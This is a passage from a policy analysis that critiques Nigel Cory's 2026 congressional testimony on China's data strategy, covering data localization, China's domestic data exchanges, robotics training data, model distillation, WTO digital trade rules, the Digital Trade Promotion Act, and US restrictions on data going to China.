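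Cory sees a conflict between local storage rules, such as Vietnam's 2022 decree, and the demands of Chinese authorities. The conflict is smaller than he suggests, because a storage rule does not stop someone in China from accessing the stored data remotely. A local ban on disclosure could conflict with a Chinese request, but a weak regulator may struggle to enforce it.

### Whether China sets out to collect foreign data

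Cory admits that public evidence cannot settle whether gathering foreign data is "a deliberate state objective" of China's digital expansion or incidental to commercial growth. At the same hearing, co-chair Leland Miller expressed no such doubt, saying Beijing had built a system to "hoard its own data and systematically vacuum up ours" (U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, *Taking a Bigger Byte*, hearing transcript, 2026). Two months later, he told a Senate committee that Beijing now treats data as "an instrument of state power" (Miller, *Chinese Data Dominance and the Weaponization of Data Against American Citizens*, 2026).

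Much of Miller's evidence at the hearing concerned hacking, including the 2015 breach of the US government's personnel office, which exposed data on 22.5 million Americans. He also said Chinese scientists had lawfully obtained data from British biobanks and American genomic databases. These cases show that China obtains valuable foreign data without relying on shopping apps or Chinese cloud contracts, and the hacking shows that the state seeks some of it deliberately. Arcesati notes that hostile buyers can also get Americans' data from unregulated brokers, so banning a Chinese platform would leave that source open.

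Johnson (2023), in *China's Grand Strategy for Global Data Dominance*, uses party documents to argue that Beijing has a deliberate plan to absorb as much of the world's data as it can while exporting as little as possible. He concedes that the documents give fewer details about implementation, partly, he says, because party work inside companies is secretive. His sources are better evidence of Beijing's ambition than of how much data Chinese companies actually pass on.

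Cory answers that intent matters less than it seems, because the state can ask for the data later even if nobody planned to collect it. This still holds as a security argument despite his admission. A health ministry choosing a cloud provider has to consider what a future government might demand during the contract, and it cannot rely on present intentions it cannot check.

The argument does not apply to AI, because a legal power to obtain data can help train models only if it is used. Chinese platforms can use what they learn from Indonesian shoppers to improve their own recommendations without any state access, just as American platforms learn from their users. To show that state access gives China an additional advantage, Cory would need evidence that data from overseas customers reaches government databases or other Chinese developers, and he offers none. Secrecy makes such evidence hard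 to find, so its absence should not reassure the health ministry much. But secrecy is not evidence that the data is being shared, and "expand the inflow" remains a hypothesis about state policy.

### Data markets at home

China's most visible effort to supply data for AI is domestic. In 2020 it formally named data a factor of production, alongside land, labor, capital and technology. The Data Twenty Articles, a December 2022 policy document, set out how companies might trade it. They leave ownership of data unsettled and define three rights instead: to hold data, to process and use it, and to operate products made from it. For example, a truck maker could hold the sensor records from its vehicles, let an engineering firm analyze them, and license a third company to sell the resulting maintenance forecasts.

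The National Data Bureau, set up in October 2023, is responsible for turning this policy into a national market and getting data used. The CAC is responsible for security, which Cory expects to prevail whenever the two goals conflict. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *The People's Republic of Data* (2026) explains why the market could matter for AI. Leading developers have already used most of the public web for training, but data inside companies and machines remains scarce. China's exchanges and industrial programs are designed to bring that data into circulation.

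The exchanges have been disappointing so far. Cory reports that annual trading at the first, in Guiyang, was less than 5 million yuan before it was restructured. By mid-2023, Guiyang, Shenzhen and Guangzhou had each passed 1 billion yuan, still tiny compared with the national data industry, which officials valued at 5.86 trillion yuan in 2024. The comparison somewhat exaggerates the failure, since the industry includes much more than sales of datasets. The Commission reports that the share of data transactions made through or registered with official exchanges rose from under 5 percent in 2021 to about 20 percent in 2024. It cautions that trading totals are unreliable, and that government agencies and state-owned enterprises accounted for most of the data sold at Guiyang as of 2023.

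Cory blames the weak trade in data on state controls. Companies hesitate to sell data when ownership is unclear and a sale might breach a security rule. In December 2024, a district of Chongqing suspended its first public bidding for digital assets, which lawyers attributed to such problems. This is one of the more convincing parts of his testimony, but it weakens his larger claim. If the controls keep Chinese companies from trading data with one another, they hinder Chinese AI as well as foreign companies.

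### Robot training data

Cory's strongest example of a Chinese data advantage is robotics. Developers can train a language model on existing text, but a robot that folds laundry or sorts parts has to learn from recordings of physical movement, which someone has to make. At one government center in Hubei, close to 100 humanoid robots under human control practice tasks such as ironing and wiping tables hundreds of times a day. Cory counts more than 40 state-funded centers announced by December 2025, with about two dozen operating. His footnote for the count cites a RAND report from June 2025, so the figure must come from another source.

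In November 2024 the industry ministry issued a technical standard meant to let companies pool recordings from different robots. State-funded innovation centers in Beijing and Shanghai also share training data with smaller firms. The United States has no comparable public program, though the number of centers is little indication of whether a robot trained on staged ironing will cope with a real factory.

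The program does not depend on the strategy Cory describes. Chinese workers make the recordings in China with state money, so it needs no foreign data and no export controls. The robot makers AgiBot and Fourier have released training datasets openly, which makes some of the results available abroad. Cory cites RAND's view that they did so because of state pressure to build shared infrastructure. The robotics case therefore supports a claim about the advantage China gains from industrial policy rather than from restricting or capturing data.

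His remedy, also an industrial policy, is a National Industrial Robotics Data Foundry anchored in the ARM Institute, a robotics consortium with more than 450 members. Each manufacturer would keep its raw data on its own systems and share only anonymized derivatives and model weights, the numbers a model learns in training. The US standards agency would write a common data format, and five to eight regional test sites would give small manufacturers access to robots they could not afford.

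Manufacturers are unlikely to show competitors how their production lines work. The design addresses this obstacle but does not fully remove it, because weights can reveal something about the data behind them and the companies with the most data have the least to gain from sharing. Cory does not estimate the cost or explain what would persuade those companies to join.

### Copied outputs and downloadable models

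Cory's more direct example of data flowing into China is distillation, in which a developer trains a "student" model on the answers of a stronger "teacher." This costs less than building the same abilities from scratch, and developers routinely do it with their own models. At the April hearing, Andrew Lohn of Georgetown University said Alphabet, OpenAI and Anthropic had all accused China of using American outputs to train copies. Cory calls this a new dimension of China's data acquisition and argues that it partly undercuts US controls on AI chips, because a developer that trains on a rival's answers needs less computing power. He accepts that it may be easier to treat distillation as a breach of the companies' terms of service than as theft of intellectual property. If the accusations are right, Chinese developers obtained these valuable outputs as customers of American services, without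 needing the National Intelligence Law.

The argument about state access is harder to apply to Chinese models with downloadable weights. A hospital in Jakarta can run one on its own servers, even with no internet connection, without sending patients' records to the developer. Chinese officials could then invoke Article 35 against the developer and get nothing about those patients. If the hospital instead uses the developer's app or rents the model through a Chinese cloud service, its questions go to a company that Beijing can compel to hand them over, even if the model is identical.

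Downloadable models may still help China obtain industrial data. Staheli (2026), in *Chinese Data Strategy and Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, told the Commission that cheap open models make it easier to put AI into factories and warehouses, where deployments could gain access to streams of sensor data. Cory similarly argues that factory use generates data that improves the next models. This is plausible within China because the state encourages companies to pool data. Abroad, the data reaches the supplier only through a connection, such as a robot that reports its movements to the manufacturer for maintenance. A foreign factory can use the downloaded model and refuse that connection, so a government worried about Chinese access would do better to regulate the connection than to ban the model.

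## Trade rules as the answer to China

The United States cannot rewrite China's data laws, so Cory wants it to lead other countries in writing trade rules that protect cross-border data flows and forbid data localization. American negotiators generally pursued such rules until October 2023, when the Biden administration stopped supporting them in e-commerce talks among a group of World Trade Organization members that included China.

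### The reversal of October 2023

The Office of the US Trade Representative (USTR), which negotiates trade agreements, dropped its support at the World Trade Organization (WTO) for provisions that would have protected data flows, banned forced localization and kept governments from demanding companies' source code. It also suspended digital trade talks with a group of Indo-Pacific countries. In April 2026 Cory called the WTO decision a withdrawal from the negotiations, but the United States dropped only its proposals and remained in the negotiations.

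The administration said it needed "policy space" because Congress had not yet decided how to regulate privacy and other digital issues. Katherine Tai, then the trade representative, said that getting ahead of those decisions would be "massive malpractice" and probably "policy suicide," according to ITIF's *USTR Tai's Justification to Take a Time-out on Digital Trade* (2023). CEPA's *Has the US Abdicated Global Digital Leadership* reports that her office also wanted room to deal with anticompetitive behavior by digital companies. The worry was reasonable in principle, because a promise to trading partners never to demand source code might hinder a later Congress that wanted regulators to inspect an algorithm.

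Members of both parties objected. Ron Wyden, the Democratic chairman of the Senate Finance Committee, called the decision "a win for China, plain and simple" in the committee's *Wyden Statement on Ambassador Tai's Decision to Abandon Digital Trade Leadership*. Cory and Sacks (2023) agreed in *China Gains as U.S. Abandons Digital Policy Negotiations*, an article for the website Lawfare. They accepted that American politicians often bring China into domestic debates on tenuous grounds, but thought the charge was fair this time.

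Much of Cory and Sacks's argument concerns exceptions to trade rules on data flows. These exceptions let governments restrict data for legitimate purposes, but negotiators disagree about who decides whether a restriction qualifies. A government might, for example, cite national security to order online shops to keep all customer records in the country. Under the wording that Australia, Japan and Singapore wanted at the WTO, the order would have to be necessary and proportionate, so another member could challenge it. Under the "self-judging" exception that China favors, the government itself would decide whether the order qualified. Cory and Sacks argued that Washington had helped Beijing's case by asking for more policy space.

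They also replied to Tai's reasons, arguing that digital trade rules leave countries free to regulate as long as their laws treat all firms the same. They wrote that the US-Mexico-Canada Agreement had not stopped California's privacy act, but that example is weak because California passed the act in 2018, two years before the agreement took effect. A better example they gave is the European Union, which adopted its AI Act after making promises about source code in its trade agreement with Britain.

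Cory and Sacks predicted that localization would probably accelerate, and were particularly concerned about India and Indonesia, which had recently passed privacy laws without localization requirements. More than two years later, *Written Testimony of Nigel Cory* (Cory 2026) still described a return to localization in those two countries as a possibility. By then the Trump administration had resumed American pressure, so the forecast was tested only briefly. China relaxed its export approvals in March 2024, which Cory and Sacks had expected and attributed to its slowing economy and falling foreign investment.

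### Cyber sovereignty and the World Data Organization

China promotes an alternative that it calls cyber sovereignty. Cory and Sinha describe this as the view that a government may take any action on data that it considers necessary for security or economic development. They cite a 2022 NBR volume to which Cory contributed a chapter on global digital rules. China has advanced cyber sovereignty at the United Nations and in proposals such as its Global Initiative on Data Security.

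The Regional Comprehensive Economic Partnership, an Asian trade agreement that includes China, for example, has provisions on data transfers, but each member essentially decides for itself when it may depart from them, and no other member can take it to dispute settlement. China also works through technical standards. The Chinese committee that turns CAC policy into standards represents the country on the main international body for cybersecurity and privacy standards, and its priorities for 2025 included taking a leading role there.

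On March 30, 2026, China held the founding assembly of the World Data Organization in Beijing. The organization is formally non-governmental, and its stated aims include narrowing the "data divide" between countries and reducing what multinational companies spend on complying with different data laws. It began with more than 200 members from over 40 countries, including companies, universities and think tanks. It cannot make binding rules, but it plans to recommend standards and aims to be an influential international platform by 2030.

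Cory writes that the organization has enough members to shape agendas and build coalitions, and calls it the capstone of a decade of Chinese strategy. In the same testimony, he warns that it "may not turn into anything major," like the data flow initiative that China announced in November 2024, which had led to nothing further. The evidence so far fits the warning better. The members are mostly not governments and have no rules to adopt, so their number is weak evidence of influence. Cory advises the U.S.-China Commission to track which developing countries join and on what terms, whether the discussions produce anything, and how the results compare with international standards and US policy.

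### The Digital Trade Promotion Act

Cory's first recommendation to Congress is the U.S. Senate's *Digital Trade Promotion Act of 2025* (2025), a bill that two Republican and two Democratic senators introduced that December. It would let the President negotiate digital trade agreements with "trusted trade partners." Each agreement would have to provide for free data flows, ban localization and discriminatory digital taxes, and stop governments from demanding source code or algorithms as a condition of market access.

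The President would notify Congress 60 days before starting talks and report to it 60 days before concluding an agreement. Congress would then have 30 days to review the text, and either house could extend the review by 60 days and then by another 30. The agreement would take effect unless Congress enacted a joint resolution against it. Because a president can veto such a resolution, opponents would normally need two-thirds of both houses to block the agreement. If a partner later broke its commitments, the President could suspend the agreement, negotiate compensation or take other action.

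The act would do less than Cory says to write American positions into law and prevent another reversal like the one in 2023. Under the bill, the President "may" negotiate but does not have to, and it does not specify which positions USTR must support at the WTO. An administration that shared Tai's view could leave the power unused. The bill also requires exceptions for "legitimate public policy objectives and national security" without limiting them to necessary or proportionate measures, so negotiators could agree to the kind of broad exception that Cory and Sacks criticized.

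CCIA (2025), the technology trade group whose count of barriers Cory uses, welcomed the bill the day it was introduced. In June 2026, PolicySoup's bill tracker, *Digital Trade Promotion Act of 2025* (2025), still listed it in the Senate Finance Committee, with no hearings or amendments. Unless Congress passes it before the current session ends in early January 2027, its sponsors will have to introduce it again.

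The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, to which Cory addressed his April proposals, can only advise Congress. Its 2024 annual report recommended digital trade agreements with strong provisions on data flows. In August 2026 its vice chair, Mike Kuiken, said its most important recommendation was a national data strategy, along with a study of how the government could treat data as an economic asset. The Chinese news site 观察者网 carried his remarks in *刚访华不久，美国会机构就嚷嚷* (2026), a hostile account of a Reuters story. A national data strategy is closer to Cory's plan for sharing robotics data than to his trade agenda. The commission's *2026 Annual Report to Congress* (2026), released on November 18, includes a chapter on how China turns data into "assets and ammunition." The report makes 30 recommendations, ten of them priorities, according to Radio Free Asia's *美国会对华年度报告出炉* (2026).

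### What the rules leave out for workers

Dan Mauer of the Communications Workers of America, a union that has long fought the offshoring of call center jobs, objected to agreements of this kind at the January 2026 hearing where Cory testified. He said recent agreements gave multinational companies robust protection for their source code and let them transfer data wherever they liked, but lacked meaningful protections for workers, consumers or market transparency (Mauer, 2026, *Testimony of Dan Mauer*).

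Call center work can move to the Philippines only if customer records can move there too. Mauer added that the threat of offshoring can weaken workers even when their jobs stay, and cited a survey in which 79 percent of call center workers worried that offshoring could lead to layoffs. He was also concerned that employers increasingly use software to assign tasks, set pay and discipline staff, and that rules shielding its source code could make discrimination harder to find. He pointed out that USTR refuses to sign agreements that would force changes in American law. He argued that American agreements therefore cannot set high standards for AI or privacy while federal law has few rules on either.

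Mauer did not mention Cory or the Digital Trade Promotion Act, but the bill supports part of his complaint. It mentions worker rights in its opening statement of principles but leaves them out of the list of what each agreement must contain. That list does include protecting consumers who shop online.

Cory argues that trade rules leave room for domestic law. This partly answers the objections about consumers and source code, provided that Congress passes such laws and negotiators write adequate exceptions. On jobs, he says that digital exports support high-wage employment and give companies money to reinvest at home. That may be true for software engineers, but it doesn't help a call center worker in Ohio whose job moves to Manila. Cory doesn't answer the objection about offshoring, and his proposals include no labor standards.

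### Returning to the WTO

Cory wants Congress to direct the administration back into the WTO talks with a clear position in favor of data flows and against localization. There is less left to negotiate than in 2023, because the participants concluded an Agreement on Electronic Commerce in July 2024, which Cory says had no meaningful American input on data flows. The World Economic Forum's *MC14 in Yaoundé* (2026) lists digital trade facilitation, consumer protection, electronic payments and data protection among the topics the agreement covers, but not free data flows or a ban on localization. To add them, an American negotiator would have to persuade other governments to reopen a finished text.

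The WTO's ministerial conference in Yaoundé, Cameroon, in March 2026 showed that even an old commitment is hard to keep. Since 1998, members had promised not to charge customs duties on electronic transmissions, such as software downloads. In January, Cory had called a durable and ideally permanent extension of this moratorium "an immediate priority." The moratorium instead expired on March 30, the day of the World Data Organization's founding assembly. Governments are now free to charge such duties, though the expiry does not itself impose any.

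Accounts of the failure differ. According to USTR's *Press Release Regarding the WTO's 14th Ministerial Conference* (2026), 164 members had agreed to extend the moratorium to the end of 2030, but Brazil and Turkey blocked it. Down To Earth's *WTO MC14* (2026) reported that Brazil would accept only about two years and blamed the deadlock on the US refusal to accept a short extension. Both accounts can be right, because they describe objections to extensions of different lengths.

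After the conference failed, 66 members accounting for about 70 percent of world trade decided to apply the e-commerce agreement among themselves on an interim basis, including a promise not to charge digital duties. A coalition like this can act without Brazil's consent, but its rules bind only the governments that join. A new rule on data flows would also bind only those that join, and China could decline to sign it or accept it only with an exception that lets China decide for itself when the exception applies.

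Cory's best answer to this problem is that the contest is mostly about other countries. In his April testimony, he argues that governments across the developing world are now deciding which model of data governance becomes the global default. He proposes a digital trade agreement with Southeast Asia, along with American financing for data centers there. The agreement could keep those markets open to American cloud companies even if China didn't sign it, but it would not lift the Great Firewall or change how the CAC approves data exports. Cory goes too far in saying that China's laws "are designed to exploit the absence of binding international rules," since Beijing could keep all of those laws by staying outside the agreement.

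### Enforcement and penalties

Governments that accept binding rules do not always enforce them. The Comprehensive and Progressive Agreement for Trans-Pacific Partnership (CPTPP), whose members include Australia, Japan and Vietnam, was the first major trade agreement to prohibit data localization and restrictions on data flows. Vietnam has localization requirements anyway, and Cory and Sinha concede that no other member has brought a case against it. The United States cannot bring one because it is not a member. Cory and Sinha reply, correctly, that the provisions must be enforced to mean anything, but that does not explain why governments that wanted the rules have not used them, or why they would act differently under a new agreement.

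Cory recommends a "stick-and-carrot" strategy for Washington. The United States would offer technical help and development finance to countries that keep their digital markets open, and threaten escalating trade measures against those that target American firms. He also wants Congress to presume that localization rules and similar demands restrict trade unless they are clearly necessary and proportionate.

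The Trump administration already works in much this way. Cory credits it with "major wins" in bilateral talks, including Indonesia's commitment on transfers of personal data and India's removal of a digital services tax. The News/Media Alliance's *USTR Announces Trade Policy Agenda and Annual Report* (2026) lists more such deals first among the priorities that USTR sent to Congress in March 2026. None of the concessions Cory lists came from China. The concessions that threats have won also do not yet seem secure. Cory passes on anecdotal reports that Indonesia, India, South Korea and Thailand are considering how to go back on their promises, and he accuses the EU of breaking commitments it made in August 2025.

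Penalties also conflict with another of his recommendations. Cory and Sinha report that American allies increasingly fear being arbitrarily cut off from US chips and digital services, and therefore recommend keeping data policy separate from other disputes. Threatening trade retaliation over a country's cloud rules ties data policy to trade and gives that country another reason to build its own cloud.

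### Certificates, government access and trusted clouds

Three of Cory's proposals rely on trust between partners more than on binding trade law. The most developed is the Global Cross-Border Privacy Rules (Global CBPR) system, which launched in June 2025. To get a certificate, a company has an approved "accountability agent" audit its privacy practices against a common baseline. Member governments keep their own privacy laws. A retailer in Singapore could show the same certificate to regulators and business partners in Japan and Canada.

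The United States and several partners moved the system out of APEC in 2022, partly because China opposed its growth there. At its launch it covered about 100 certified companies with more than 2,000 subsidiaries and other entities. Cory counts thirteen members, but this appears to include associates such as Britain. Elsewhere he describes Britain as still considering membership. He wants India and Indonesia to join next. India would be hard to persuade, since concerns about data sovereignty kept it out of the WTO e-commerce talks.

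Global CBPR binds only companies that volunteer, and it does not stop a government from requiring localization. Cory says it distinguishes companies under the rule of law from those that the Chinese state can compel. But the certification audit examines how a company handles data, not what its government can demand. Cory acknowledges this gap by proposing a separate forum on government access to data. He also wants Congress to recognize CBPR certificates as a valid basis for data transfers. That would help less than recognition abroad, because US federal law puts few general limits on sending personal data out of the country.

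The new forum would build on a declaration that OECD members adopted in December 2022, which rejects government access to private companies' data that is "unconstrained, unreasonable, arbitrary or disproportionate." The declaration is political and has no legal force. Cory proposes to turn it into legal checklists and risk ratings for particular countries. A Japanese regulator deciding whether a bank may send records abroad could then check whether the destination has independent courts and publishes figures on government requests.

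China would do badly on such a test, for the reasons Cory gives about its courts and secrecy. The test would also apply to the United States. European courts have twice struck down arrangements for sending personal data to America, and Cory and Sinha note that the Trump administration fired key personnel involved in the current one. They defend the United States by arguing that the country has reformed its surveillance laws and negotiated safeguards with the EU.

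The trusted cloud scheme would apply the same idea to government purchasing. The United States and its allies would agree on a catalog of security controls, audits and rules on state access. If a ministry in Jakarta received a cheap Chinese bid and a more expensive American one, it could compare them on these criteria as well as price. In April 2026 Cory was still asking Congress to have the administration set up the scheme. He promised it would protect sensitive data and give American and allied providers "a credible, verifiable competitive advantage."

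Cory has criticized Europe's sovereign cloud plans for assessing providers by nationality instead of technology. Yet his own criteria would exclude a Chinese provider with excellent security because of what Beijing can demand from it. He can point to a real difference, since an American company can contest a government order before an independent judge. But European officials who worry about the CLOUD Act, which lets American authorities demand data that US providers store abroad, have the same kind of concern about American companies.

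### American limits on data going to China

The United States now restricts data exports itself. The Justice Department's Data Security Program limits transactions that could give China and other "countries of concern" access to Americans' sensitive personal data in bulk, or to government-related data. The department issued enforcement guidance in April 2025, and further duties to vet partners, conduct audits and file reports followed that October. Some lawyers compare the program to export controls.

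Cory and Sinha call it ironic that the United States and others have "adopted elements of China's restrictive approach" in response to threats from China. In April 2026 Cory described the United States and China as converging, with both treating some personal data as a matter of national security. He warned that other governments might be pressured to choose sides.

Cory does not want to repeal the program and recommends the American experience as a template for allies. Unlike China's approval rules, which apply wherever the data is going, the American program names particular countries. He cites the Commerce Department's rule on Chinese technology in connected cars as a model for other security restrictions. Officials first considered covering everything in the vehicle, then narrowed the rule to operating systems and the main control software after long consultation with industry. By contrast,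 he says the department's stalled work on Chinese components in cloud services and data centers lacks a clear objective and adequate coordination with trade officials.

Narrow restrictions limit the damage to trade, but they do not make the American position consistent. Any agreement on data flows that the United States signs will need a security exception wide enough for its own program, and China could use the same wording to defend its controls on important data. Cory asks for "narrow, well-defined" exceptions that no government can use as a pretext, but he does not suggest wording that would allow the American restrictions and forbid the Chinese ones. An independent panel might tell them apart case by case, but the United States would have to let the panel review American security decisions.
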